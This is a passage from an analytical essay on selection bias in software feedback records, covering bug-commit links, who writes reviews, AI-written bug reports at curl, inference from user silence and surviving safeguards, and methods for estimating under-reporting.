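A second link can be lost later, when someone fixes the program. If the commit message gives the report's number, a reader can trace the changed code to the complaint behind it. In *Fair and Balanced?*, Bird, Bachmann and colleagues (2009) searched for these numbers in open-source projects. They counted a link if the report existed and someone had recorded work on fixing it within seven days of the commit.

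| Project | Bugs marked as fixed | Bugs with a link to a commit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetBeans | 68,299 | 37,498 | 55% |
| Apache web server | 1,383 | 686 | 50% |
| Gnome | 117,021 | 45,527 | 39% |
| Eclipse | 113,877 | 34,914 | 31% |
| AspectJ | 1,121 | 343 | 31% |
| OpenOffice | 33,924 | 2,754 | 8% |

Bird and colleagues found that serious bugs were less likely than minor ones to have a link, although they had expected developers to take more care over serious bugs. In the Apache project, 63% of fixed minor bugs had a link, but only 15% of fixed "blockers", the bugs that stop people working and have no workaround. Links also became rarer as severity rose in Eclipse and Gnome. The researchers found no sign that bugs closed shortly before a release were less likely to have a link, as they might be if haste were the cause.

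In Eclipse, fixed bugs with a link also tended to have been closed by more experienced people. The median fixed bug was closed by someone who had already closed 188 others, while the median for those with a link was 457. AspectJ showed neither pattern, probably because three people with similar habits had closed 81% of its fixed bugs.

These gaps make intent harder to recover because the reason for a change is often in the tracker entry and not in the commit message. A reader who follows links from the code will find reasons for small repairs by experienced developers more easily than for urgent repairs by newcomers. A program trained on linked fixes can learn the same bias. When Bird and colleagues trained a bug predictor only on minor bugs, it was better at finding minor bugs than serious ones.

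Better tools may help. In *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010), Nguyen, Adams and Hassan repeated the analysis on IBM's Jazz project, where developers had to name a tracker entry whenever they submitted a change. They found that 82% of fixed entries had a link, and serious bugs were no less likely to have one than minor bugs, but experienced developers were still over-represented. Jazz also had paid staff who were building the tracker they used, so the rule about naming an entry may not be the only reason for the improvement.

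Nguyen and colleagues also read 50 of the fixed entries that had no link. About half described problems that seemed to have gone away because of another change. Another 18% led to changes outside the code, such as new instructions on a wiki, and 10% were questions or announcements. So a missing link doesn't always mean someone forgot to record it, and some of the gaps in the open-source projects probably have similar causes.

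### Whether open projects lose less

Aranda and Venolia reasonably acknowledge that their result may apply less to open-source projects, whose members mostly communicate in writing and keep what they write. Moodle's forum posts, for example, can still be searched, whereas a corridor conversation at Microsoft is lost once the people who had it forget it.

Moodle answers the objection only in part. Its discussions survive, but a reader of the tracker usually gets no pointer to them.

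The open projects did worse than Microsoft at linking reports to code. The Microsoft survey found 23% of links missing, while the share ranged from 45% to 92% in the projects that Bird and colleagues studied. The comparison is rough, because the survey counted only bugs fixed by a code change and Bird and colleagues counted every bug marked as fixed. Written discussion doesn't guarantee accurate fields either. Herzig and colleagues found that a third of "bug" reports were something else, and the projects they studied were all open source.

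The 3.5% figure is much weaker evidence of loss than it appears, because nobody knows how many of the 23,169 requests began in a forum. If 2,000 did, the 818 links would cover 41% of them, compared with about 5% if 15,000 did. Six of the eight developers heard directly from stakeholders, so some requests never had a forum discussion to link to. Even in an open project, such private conversations can leave no public record.

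Forum posts can also link to the tracker. K C and Bokaei Hosseini cite earlier work by Tizard and colleagues, who found many forum posts about the Firefox browser and the VLC media player that linked to tracker entries or documentation. The Moodle count covered only links from the tracker to the forum, so it would have missed links in this direction.

Aranda and Venolia checked individual entries with the people behind them and found that seven in ten were misleading. K C and Bokaei Hosseini did not do this, so their Moodle study has no comparable figure. Getting one would mean asking the people who wrote a sample of forum posts whether the tracker entry still described what they had wanted. Until someone does this, it is fair to assume that open projects keep more of the original words but often fail to connect them to the entry. When a Moodle request has no reason and no link, it is still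 worth searching the forums before concluding that nobody gave a reason.

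## Who complains and who does not

Even if every forum post survived with a link to its tracker entry, the record would contain only what people chose to write. This can cause selection bias, the error that results when the people in a sample (here, everyone who wrote to the team) differ from the wider group (all stakeholders) in a way that affects the answer. The size of the error depends largely on the reporting rate, the chance that someone who meets a problem reports it. If everyone had the same rate, the record would be incomplete but roughly representative.

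Suppose that 2% of the calendar's 10,000 travellers complain about the time conversion, and 0.02% of its 90,000 office users write to praise it. The team receives 200 complaints and 18 messages of praise, so 92% of the messages oppose a feature that 90% of users rely on. The ratio in the record is the ratio of the two groups' sizes multiplied by the ratio of their rates of writing:

(10,000 ÷ 90,000) × (2% ÷ 0.02%) = 1/9 × 100 ≈ 11

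Suppose satisfied office users outnumber dissatisfied travellers nine to one, but the travellers are a hundred times as likely to write. The record would then contain about eleven complaints for every message of praise. A much smaller difference would still mislead a reader, because complaints would outnumber praise whenever travellers were more than nine times as likely to write.

Everyone in this example is honest, but office users have no reason to complain while the conversion works. If the team removed it and 2% of office users complained, the next batch would contain 1,800 complaints about the removal. Complaints therefore tend to make a program's current behaviour look less popular than it is.

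### Three ways to get 200 complaints

People who mine feedback often treat the number of complaints as a measure of importance. For example, *From Online User Feedback to Requirements* (2025) describes sorting app reviews by type and counting them to show how important users think each need is. But a large number can mean that a problem affects many people, that it affects a few people badly, or that the people it affects find it easy to write. The earlier model of complaining as a choice gives about the same total in all three cases:

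| People affected | Effort of writing | Chance that each one writes | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, mildly harmed | 5 | 0.02 | About 200 |
| 400, badly harmed | 5 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 270, mildly harmed | 0 | 0.73 | About 200 |

The 270 might be developers who file reports every week. The wording of the complaints may help tell these cases apart, since people who missed meetings will often mention it, but the total can't. A reader who knew which case applied would still have to decide how much weight to give strong feeling.

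### Users who leave without a word

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two responses to a product or organisation that gets worse. People can leave, for example by switching to a competitor, which Hirschman calls exit, or they can stay and press for change, which he calls voice. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice time to work. Exit can hurt a firm badly enough to make it act, but managers learn little from it about what went wrong, because most people who leave aren't trying to improve anything.

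Hirschman arrived at the idea while trying to explain why Nigeria's railways competed so poorly with trucks. As The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts, the businesses with cargo to ship, potentially the most vocal customers, quickly moved to trucks. The government owned and subsidised the railways, so their managers had little reason to worry about the lost business.

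Software users can often leave even more easily. Suppose a fifth of the calendar's travellers switch to another calendar every year and the rest keep complaining at a rate of 2%. Complaints would fall from 200 to 160 the next year and 128 the year after, even though nobody had fixed anything. If the most annoyed travellers left first, complaints would fall faster, and a manager could easily mistake the drop for people getting used to the conversion.

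Complaints also depend on whether people have alternatives. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model in which customers are more likely to complain when few firms serve a market, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. If software works the same way, a calendar that an employer requires will attract more complaints than an equally irritating free calendar with a dozen rivals. The difference in complaints would then reflect the users' alternatives more than the quality of the calendars.

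### Surveys of who writes

App stores rarely reveal who their reviewers are, so Tizard, Rietz and colleagues, in *Voice of the Users* (2021), surveyed 1,040 software users in December 2019 about app stores, product forums and social media. Only 31% had ever written about software on any of the three, and 78% of those had used just one.

| Group | App stores | Product forums | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
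| Men | 20.3% | 18.0% | 8.2% |
| Women | 14.5% | 8.2% | 5.7% |
| Have worked in software | 27.5% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| Have not worked in software | 16.3% | 12.2% | 6.0% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one between men and women on social media. Men made up 56% of the men and women surveyed, but about 74% of those who had written on a forum (103 of 140). The published figures don't separate gender from profession, so profession may explain part of this gap.

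Each channel also attracts different kinds of messages. On app stores, 65% of the people who wrote did so partly to show appreciation. On forums, only 26% did, while 70% wanted help. The calendar's 18 messages of praise would probably be in the app store, and someone who read only the forum might find none. Prompts also affect who leaves a review. Of those who had reviewed an app, 32% had done so only when the app asked them to. Some people said they gave a rating just to stop the requests.

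In November 2020, a second survey asked 936 people why they had kept quiet when software disappointed them. Respondents rated seven suggested reasons, and the same three came top for every channel:

- They would look for an existing answer online (78% for app stores, 83% for forums).
- They would look for another app (78% for app stores).
- They thought a resolution would take too long (78% for app stores).

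Some people leave instead of complaining, which Hirschman called exit. Others find an old thread about their problem and have no need to start a new one. A single well-answered thread may therefore represent hundreds of people, while an unanswered problem keeps drawing new posts.

Many people also didn't know that writing could change anything. For app stores, 48% said they didn't know this (55% of women and 41% of men). Women were also more likely to find app stores confusing. The paper's figures by gender for forums are less reliable, because it reports that 67% of men and 57% of women looked for an existing answer, which can't be consistent with its overall figure of 83%.

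The researchers supplied the reasons and people could agree with all of them, so the percentages don't show which reason mattered most. In a space for other reasons, 51 people wrote that an app review took too much effort, and ten said they didn't want to create a forum account.

The surveys used convenience samples, recruited through universities, social media and public places in Auckland. Students made up 62% of the first sample and 80% of the second. Respondents reported their own habits, and nobody checked their answers against real posts. People willing to fill in a survey may be more willing to write reviews, in which case the 31% figure is too high. The differences between groups are probably more reliable than the percentages, but they may not hold for a calendar whose users are mostly office staff in their forties.

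Developers can be confident that they know their users without such information. Superbloom's *Feedback and Knowing your Users* describes research on open-source projects that make software for scientists. No survey participant answered "No" when asked whether they had a good sense of who their users were. But most had formed that sense through issue trackers, forums, calls and conferences, which beginners and people with little time or money rarely use.

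### Gender, age and country in the record itself

Tizard and colleagues describe a study in which Guzman and Rojas guessed the gender of reviewers on Apple's app store from their usernames. By their estimate, men wrote 57% of the reviews overall and 83% in India, but women wrote 67% in Australia. The gender of an app's typical reviewer may therefore differ between countries.

Guzman and Rojas found no significant difference in what men and women wrote, but Fischer, Tabbassum and Guzmán (2024) did. *Do User Backgrounds Matter?* analysed 2,911 tweets and app reviews and found that, in tweets, women sent more bug reports than men. The effect of gender on content varied by country, and country also affected review length and ratings. A lower average rating from one country therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the app works worse there.

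In a separate paper that shares the main title *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and colleagues (2021) compared Germany and China using 1,376 survey responses. People in the two countries differed in which channels they used and in their reasons for writing or staying silent.

The age group most likely to give feedback may still make up a small share of the people who give it. *Along the Margins* (2023) summarises earlier research as showing that most people who give feedback are aged 35 to 44. In Tizard and colleagues' first survey, this age group had the highest rate, with 34% having reviewed an app, but it contained only 50 people and so supplied about 17 of the 189 reviewers. *Along the Margins* also reports that its researchers knew of no earlier study of how marginalised communities give feedback on software.

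Recent work has mostly studied what people write about. *Age Matters* (2026) looks for discussions of age in reviews of 70 Android apps. These discussions can show that an app's text is too small for older people, but not how many older people wrote reviews, since a grandchild may have written the complaint.

Researchers can add bias when they collect reviews. *User Reviews as a Source for Usability Requirements* (2026) took them in the store's "most relevant" order because the newest reviews might all concern one update, and sorting by rating would pick out extreme opinions. This avoids both problems, but the store's ranking then determines which reviews are studied.

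### Campaigns and paid reviews

So far, each message has come from someone who used the program and decided independently to write. In an organised campaign, those decisions are no longer independent. If a travel website urged its readers to complain about the calendar, the travellers' reporting rate might rise from 2% to 10%. The team would then receive 1,000 complaints instead of 200, even though no more people were affected. The complaints could all be sincere, but their number would mainly depend on how well the appeal had worked.

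Paid reviews also break the first assumption, since their writers may never have opened the app. They are evidence of what the seller wants buyers to think. Tizard and colleagues mention earlier research by Martens and Maalej on sellers of small apps who pay for fake reviews because new customers look at reviews before choosing.

### AI-written reports at curl

AI systems can now produce detailed bug reports without anyone having encountered a problem. The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, with an estimated thirty billion installations. From 2019 curl ran a bug bounty that paid people to report security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published figures throughout.

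| Period | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | About 6 a month | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About 2 a week | 5% |
| Spring 2026 | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025) estimated that about 20% of the year's reports to the curl project were AI "slop", convincing text about faults that usually didn't exist. Each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours. The project asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that bounty payments would stop at the end of January, to remove the incentive for made-up reports.

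In the model of complaining, a reward weakens the evidence. In the earlier example, a complaint that took 3 units of effort raised the chance that its writer was badly harmed from 0.20 to 0.65. If a payment were worth 3 units more than the effort, nearly everyone with any complaint would write in, and the chance would stay at about 0.20. People with no complaint would also have a reason to write.

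AI could already be useful in 2025 when the team worked with the people behind the tools. That October, Stenberg wrote that the project had worked through 809 possible problems found by two AI tools, and that about 15% were real and had been fixed. Reports from strangers improved in March 2026. By April, Stenberg (2026) was reporting in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every security report involved AI and that slop was no longer a problem. In May, Stenberg put the rate at more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

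These reports are often accurate but are weak evidence of what users want. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that curl received in November 2026 from an Anthropic service that scans open-source code. The team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all minor, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Stenberg observes that users usually write because curl did something they didn't expect or want, whereas AI tends to find problems that no user has encountered.

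An AI-written report is most useful as evidence of what the documentation says the software should do, because a model can compare the code with its comments and manuals. Somebody still has to check the comparison. In May 2026, a scan of curl by Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and colleagues accepted one, and three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

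The number of reports also changed for reasons unrelated to users. The team took no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its members could rest, and Stenberg ignored the one that arrived by email. In late October the team moved minor vulnerabilities to the public issue tracker, and Stenberg then entered all 45 of the scanner's findings there separately. Someone who later counted entries by month, or by who filed them, could easily mistake these decisions for a change in the software or its users.

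Curl may be an extreme case. In 2025 it received far more noise than other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails. By April 2026, people from more than two dozen projects had told Stenberg in an informal social media poll that they saw the same rise in AI-assisted reports. But maintainers with nothing unusual to report had less reason to answer, so the poll has a selection bias too.

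### In defence of the vocal few

It may not matter that a few people write most of the reports if they are experts who notice problems before everyone else. Curl's bug bounty supports this view. Harry Sintonen filed 25 of the 69 reports that had earned a reward by October 2024.

Ko and Chilana (2010), in *User Feedback in Software Evolution*, studied a larger sample, 496,766 reports from 152,877 email addresses in Mozilla's tracker. About 80% of the addresses belonged to people who filed reports but were not Mozilla developers. The developers fixed only 13% of this group's reports, and half of the fixed reports came from about 8,000 people (6% of the group). These people had learned to write good reports over several years and were most active before a release, much like the testers a company might recruit.

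Many of the other reports added little new information. Duplicates made up 42% of the group's reports, and 70% of these described problems Mozilla had known about for more than a month. Among reports closed as incomplete, invalid or impossible to reproduce, about a third described problems already fixed in a recent version, and the rest mostly came from unusual configurations. A team that wants to find faults quickly would benefit from reading its regular reporters' submissions first.

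However, a fix shows only that developers agreed with a report, and developers may find it easier to agree with people who think as they do. Ko and Chilana also found that expertise could lead people to ask for things few others wanted. The reports that Mozilla closed as WONTFIX were typically narrow requests from experts, and in half of them developers explained that the feature would be of little use to "regular" users.

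The defence is therefore much stronger for faults than for preferences. A crash that an expert finds will probably happen to anyone who follows the same steps, so it matters little who reports it first. A preference may be shared only by people like the writer. Suppose 500 of the calendar's travellers are programmers and 20% of them complain, compared with about 1% of the other 9,500, so that each group sends about 100 complaints. The programmers might be the first to notice that breakfast had moved, and they might be right about the cause. But if they asked for a configuration file where they could write their own time zone rules, half the complaints would be requests for a remedy that suits 5% of travellers.

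## What silence shows and how to correct for it

Most of the calendar's travellers never write. Someone reading the record years later can't interview them, but Jeon and colleagues' model of how people choose still applies to them, because staying silent is one of their options.

### When silence is informative

Of the travellers in the earlier example, one in five is badly harmed and would gain 5 from a fix, and the rest are mildly harmed and would gain 1. If the trouble of writing amounts to 3 on the same scale, a badly harmed traveller stays silent 12% of the time and a mildly harmed one 88% of the time. The probability that a traveller is badly harmed and silent is 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.024, and the probability of being mildly harmed and silent is 0.8 × 0.88 = 0.704. If a traveller says nothing, the chance that they are badly harmed falls from 0.20 to 0.024 ÷ (0.024 + 0.704), or about 0.03.

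| Cost of writing | Chance that a badly harmed traveller stays silent | Chance that a mildly harmed traveller stays silent | Chance that a silent traveller is badly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

When the effort of writing a complaint is set at 7, silence lowers the estimate only to 0.18, because nearly everyone stays silent however much harm they suffer. A complaint at the same level of effort would raise it to 0.92. Silence is informative only where complaining is easy, so a project that requires a long form and an account can't assume that quiet users are satisfied.

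People also stay silent when they don't know that writing can change something, as was the case for many of the people Tizard and colleagues surveyed. If half of the travellers never write for that reason, silence at a cost of 3 lowers the estimate only to 0.13, instead of 0.03.

We can infer even less from the silence of people who are content. An office user gains nothing by writing that the conversion works. If the effort of writing counts as a loss of 3, they would stay silent about 95% of the time, whether they depended on the conversion or had never noticed it. A team can change this by announcing a plan to remove the feature. An office user who would lose 5 from the removal would then write 88% of the time, if they saw the announcement and thought an objection would save the feature.

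The developers of Go, a programming language from Google, have used announcements in this way, as one of them, Russ Cox, recounts in *Transparent Telemetry for Open-Source Projects* (2023). They announced that they would drop support for two old platforms, and both removals went smoothly. They also drafted an announcement about removing a build option that they believed had been more or less broken for years. When they released a test version, at least a few people wrote in to say they were using the option, and the developers kept it.

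One person's silence is weak evidence when writing is hard, but a whole group's silence can be strong evidence if its members decide independently whether to write. If the effort of writing is set at 7 and one traveller in five is badly harmed, each traveller has a 2.6% chance of writing. The chance that everyone stays silent is then only about 7% in a group of 100, and almost zero in a group of 1,000.

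However, the members of a group may all be silent for the same reason. In early 2020, Go's developers changed how they packaged the language for Macs and accidentally made it depend on Xcode, Apple's set of programming tools, even for some simple programs. On a Mac without Xcode, a box popped up explaining how to install it. According to Cox, users accepted this, and nobody reported the fault in three years of releases. The developers found it in late 2022 while investigating something else. Silence from more users would not have been better evidence, because they would all have seen the same box and probably accepted it too.

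### Behaviour that nobody removed

People also show what they want by what they leave in place. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) observe that a robot usually arrives in a place people have already arranged to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in the middle of the room. The vase is still intact after all the time Alice has spent there, which suggests she has been taking care not to break it.

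Their algorithm turns this into a calculation:

1. It takes a candidate reward function, which gives a weight to each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases.
2. It works out how someone with that reward function would probably have acted over the last T steps, using the same kind of exponential rule as the complaint model.
3. It adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end with the room as it is now.
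4. It adjusts the weights to make this total as large as possible.

The robot looks for the weights θ that maximise p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), where s₀ is the present state and the sum covers every past τ that ends in s₀. It then adds the inferred weights to the reward for the task Alice set, and plans with the total.

Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room, she can walk through the vase or take an equally short route round it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she goes round it half the time. If she does care, she goes round it 98% of the time. A robot that starts out undecided would put the chance that she cares at 66% after one crossing that leaves the vase intact, and at 97% after five. The longer the vase survives, the stronger the evidence that Alice cares about it, provided that she had chances to break it.

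In another test, Shah and colleagues placed the vase far from any sensible route for Alice but directly on the robot's route. Alice would have left the vase intact whether she cared about it or not, so the algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero and the robot walked through the vase. The researchers then stopped telling the algorithm where Alice had started and let it consider every possible starting point. From some of these, she would have had to pass the vase, so finding it intact was evidence that she cared about it, and the robot now avoided it.

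A safeguard in a program can be like the vase. Suppose a calendar app asks people to confirm before they delete a repeating event. Nobody complains about accidentally losing a year of meetings, because the confirmation step prevents it, and nobody writes in to praise that step either. Requirements mining would therefore miss it. A coding agent asked to reduce the number of clicks might remove the step, and people would start complaining only after it was gone.

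The history of the code can show whether the safeguard's survival means anything. If developers have rewritten the deletion screen six times and put the question back each time, they had six chances to drop it. If nobody has opened that file since the first release, the question's survival shows little, like that of the distant vase. When the history is missing, the fix that Shah and colleagues found suggests considering possible pasts in which someone thought about removing the question and decided to keep it.

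Survival can mislead in other ways. Go's accidental need for Xcode lasted through three years of releases. None of its developers wanted it, but they didn't know it was there. Developers may also keep code they dislike because removing it is difficult or risky, just as travellers stay silent when the complaint form is long. And survival is evidence only about the people who could have removed the behaviour. Users can't delete a confirmation question, so its presence doesn't show that they like it.

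A coding agent could follow a simpler policy and leave alone anything its instructions don't mention, but it would then keep many of the calendar's faults along with its safeguards. Shah and colleagues tested a robot that was penalised for every change to its surroundings. It spared even the distant vase, but it also immediately broke a moving toy train to stop the train from changing position. In another test, a battery was missing and the train was running. Their algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train kept running, and its robot fetched the next battery. The penalised robot treated using a battery as damage.

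The rooms were small simulations, and the researchers chose the relevant features by hand and gave the algorithm the rules for how everything worked. The algorithm also needed a reasonable value for T, the length of the past. When T was too long, it still learned what to avoid, but it inferred from two apples in a basket that Alice hardly wanted apples, since she could have picked many more in that time. For software, the useful measure of T is how long people worked on the relevant part. If a program is ten years old but developers stopped changing it after two, its safeguards have lasted through only two years of decisions.

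### The moment someone steps in

When someone complains after a long silence, both the silence and the complaint are evidence, because they put up with the behaviour for a time and then stopped. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) studied this with a robot arm in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people. Each person spent an hour watching the arm put blocks into holes of matching shape and colour, and could take hold of it at any time and move it elsewhere.

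The moment when a person stepped in helped a program guess the right hole if it was combined with where the person took hold and which way they first pushed, as long as the researchers left out corrections made in the last tenth of the arm's movement. When they included those corrections, adding the timing made the guesses worse. Many people waited until near the end to step in, when there was little left to learn from the timing. The timing also added nothing once the correction was complete, because people usually let go very close to the hole.

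By analogy, the date of a complaint should help most when the complaint is brief. The date adds little if a traveller has explained that breakfast must stay at 09:00, but if a review says only "rubbish since the update", the date and version may be the best clue to what went wrong. A burst of complaints just after version 5.2 suggests that a change in 5.2 caused them, although Pagano and Maalej found that reviews tend to cluster after releases anyway.

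People may complain early even when a fault is minor. Wang and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. They also tried using only the efficiency of the arm's path to predict when people would step in, which is how researchers often apply the exponential rule to corrections. A program that also used other features, such as whether the arm was heading straight for the hole, predicted this better. The complaint model probably leaves out similar influences, such as whether a user expected the program to behave differently.

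In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), Wang and Fitzgerald also used the period before the correction, when the person let the arm carry on. Using 876 of the corrections, they tested the assumption that the arm's behaviour seemed to the person a little worse at each step until they took hold. In tuning runs, a program that learned from this period predicted when the person would step in with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for one that learned from the correction itself. The program that learned from the correction was better at inferring the goal. Combining the two did well at both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single method at either.

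Both papers concern people who were watching closely and could act at once. But a calendar user may put up with a fault for two years because they are busy, then complain on the day they happen to find the form. The end of a long silence is better evidence when something else changed at the same time, such as the software version or the user's job.

### Why more counting doesn't help

Counting complaints more carefully won't correct a biased record, because the same count can result from different combinations of how many people were affected and what share of them reported it. For example, 200 complaints could come from 10,000 affected people reporting at a rate of 2%, or from all 100,000 of the calendar's users reporting at 0.2%.

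Researchers face this problem wherever they rely on reports. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (2024) describes it in crime figures and credits Moreno and Girón with the standard statement of it. The number of reports is the product of how common a problem is and how often people report it. Ten more years of counts would measure that product more precisely but still not separate the two. To separate them, a team needs either a set of cases found without relying on reports or outside information about both quantities.

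False reports add another unknown. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* shows that researchers can work out how common a harm is within a group only if they know or assume how often its members make true and false reports. Suppose 3% of the calendar's Android users report wrong times, and 10% of those with a real fault report it. If 1% of those without the fault also report one, perhaps because they set their phones to the wrong zone, then about 22% of Android users have the fault (0.10 × 0.22 + 0.01 × 0.78 ≈ 0.03). If 2% of those without the fault report one, the share is 12.5%. If 3% do, the reports are consistent with no one having the fault.

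### Weights, usage data and surveys

If a team knows each group's reporting rate, it can divide the number of messages from the group by that rate to estimate how many people share the view. For the calendar, 200 complaints from travellers at a rate of 2% represent 10,000 people, and 18 messages of praise from office users at 0.02% represent 90,000, which restores the true balance of opinion. This assumes that the rates are right and that, within each group, the people who write want the same things as those who don't. If programmers send half of the travellers' complaints, the second assumption fails unless the team gives programmers their own rate.

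Weighting also magnifies chance variation. Each message of praise represents 5,000 office users, so the estimate would have been 60,000 if 12 messages had happened to arrive instead of 18, and 125,000 if 25 had. Weighting can't correct for a group that sends no messages.

A team could estimate a reporting rate by checking its logs for how many people's calendars crashed last month and counting how many of them wrote in. If it applied that rate to other problems, it would be assuming that people report a moved breakfast as readily as a crash.

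Telemetry, the data a program sends back about how it runs, can reveal problems that nobody thinks to report. Cox points out that a count of how often Go had to rebuild its ready-made files would have shown a 100% failure rate on Macs. Go's documentation describes counters that record where in the code a Go tool crashed, and recommends them for rare bugs that otherwise go unreported.

Cox calculated that about 16,000 reports would be accurate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence, no matter how many people use Go. That holds for a random sample, so applying it to shared data assumes that the people who share resemble those who don't. Cox first proposed collecting data from everyone who didn't opt out, but soon changed the design so that people had to opt in.

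The Go Blog's *Telemetry in Go 1.23 and beyond* (2024) reports that early volunteers for one tool supplied almost no data from Windows. The team then invited some users of VS Code, a popular code editor, and the sample grew to about 1,800 a week but leaned towards its users. Collecting more data from the same volunteers would not have corrected either problem. In the mailing-list discussion *Go and telemetry* (2023), one user said that some people build a program only three or four times a year, so the system would probably miss them.

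Even complete usage data shows only what people do, so a team still has to work out why. If 95% of the calendar's users have never turned off the conversion, they may like it, or they may never have found the setting.

A team can also ask people who haven't written. Go's developers used to advertise their survey mainly through their own channels. People who don't follow those channels might answer differently (The Go Blog, 2022), so the developers began inviting randomly chosen VS Code users. *Go Developer Survey 2024 H1 Results* (Merrick and Kulesza, 2024) describes adding a second editor, GoLand, to make the sample more representative.

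In 2022 the random sample and the volunteers did not differ meaningfully on most questions. But in The Go Blog's *Go Developer Survey 2024 H2 Results* (2024), 33% of the people invited at random in one editor and 36% in the other worked on Windows, compared with 16% of the volunteers. A team that had heard only from volunteers would have underestimated Windows use by about half. Volunteers can represent a project's users well on one question and badly on another, and the team can't tell which without a random sample to compare.

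Even when people are invited to a survey at random, the results depend on who accepts. A survey today also comes too late to correct an old record, because it can't reach someone who gave up on the calendar in 2014.

### Ranges instead of single figures

When the assumptions behind a correction are doubtful, a team can report the range of answers that the evidence allows. Suppose it invites 400 randomly chosen users to a survey, 100 reply, and 10 of those say that the conversion harms them. If the other 300 are harmed at the same rate, the share harmed is 10%. If none of the 300 are harmed, it is 2.5%, and if all of them are, it is 77.5%. The team can report this range without assuming anything about the people who didn't reply, but the range doesn't account for sampling error.

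Such a wide range is rarely much use, but modest assumptions can narrow it. If each of the 200 complaints came from a different affected person, between 200 and 100,000 people are affected. If the team is also confident that the reporting rate is between 0.5% and 5%, the range narrows to between 4,000 and 40,000. That may be enough for a decision. A repair that is worthwhile for 3,000 people should go ahead, because even the lowest estimate is higher than that. If the repair is worthwhile only if at least 10,000 people are affected, the team needs better evidence about the reporting rate.

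Two overlapping lists of faults can also give an idea of how many are missing from both. Suppose the tracker contains 60 of the calendar's faults and the support emails contain 50, with 20 in both. The tracker has 40% of the faults in the emails (20 of 50), so its 60 may be about 40% of all the faults, which would put the total at about 150. The two lists together contain 90, so about 60 would be missing.

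This assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fault more likely to be on the other. If support staff had copied 10 of the 20 shared faults into the tracker, users would have reported only 50 faults there, 10 of them shared, and the same method would give a total of 250. Serious faults are also more likely to reach every list, which again makes the estimate too low.

*Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) applies a more elaborate version of the method to deaths at sea. Its model accounts for incidents with more deaths being more likely to appear in the records. The paper estimates between 6,210 and 15,701 unrecorded deaths, with 95% probability under the model, and acknowledges that some dependence between the sources may remain. The top of that range is more than twice the bottom, which suggests that the method is unlikely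 to give one exact figure for the calendar's hidden faults.

### What repeat reports reveal

City governments that rely on residents to report fallen trees and potholes face the same problem with counts. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) estimates reporting rates from the reports themselves. The first report of a fallen tree establishes that the tree is there, so any later reports of it show how readily people report a tree that exists.

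Their simplest estimate is:

reporting rate = total number of repeat reports ÷ total time observed after the first reports

Researchers observe each incident from its first report until an inspector visits or a fixed period ends. They leave the first report out of the count because incidents with no report never enter the data, so including it would make people seem quicker to report than they are. The end point also matters, because if researchers stopped just before the second report, they would always count zero repeats.

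Suppose the city observes three fallen trees in neighbourhood A for 10, 20 and 30 days after the first report of each, and receives 3, 1 and 2 repeat reports. That is 6 repeats in 60 days, or 0.1 a day, so a new incident would go unreported for 10 days on average. Neighbourhood B has 2 repeats in 100 days, or 0.02 a day, so a new incident there would go unreported for 50 days on average.

If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that an incident lasting t days gets no report is exp(−rate × t). For a fallen tree left for 20 days, this is exp(−2) = 0.14 in A and exp(−0.4) = 0.67 in B. If each neighbourhood had 100 such trees, the city would hear about 86 in A and 33 in B. Someone who counted only the reported trees would conclude that A had a much bigger problem.

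Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. They estimated that a hazardous tree was typically first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Problems with roots and pavements, which are harder to notice, took 111 and 221 days. People in areas with higher incomes and more graduates tended to report faster. Parts of the city with higher reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, so the number of incidents would have been a poor guide to who was reporting.

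The researchers tested the estimates on a storm that hit the city on 4 August 2020, because they knew roughly when the trees had fallen. When they sorted incidents into 30 groups by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays matched closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore useful for comparing groups of incidents but poor at estimating how long a particular tree lay unreported.

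### Repeat reports in an issue tracker

Liu and colleagues suggest also using their method for software bugs, such as those reported on GitHub. Bug trackers do collect many duplicate reports, as Ko and Chilana found at Mozilla, but the method needs those reports to be independent, and in a public tracker they usually aren't. Many projects ask people to search before they file, and someone who finds an existing report often adds nothing because they see that the team already knows.

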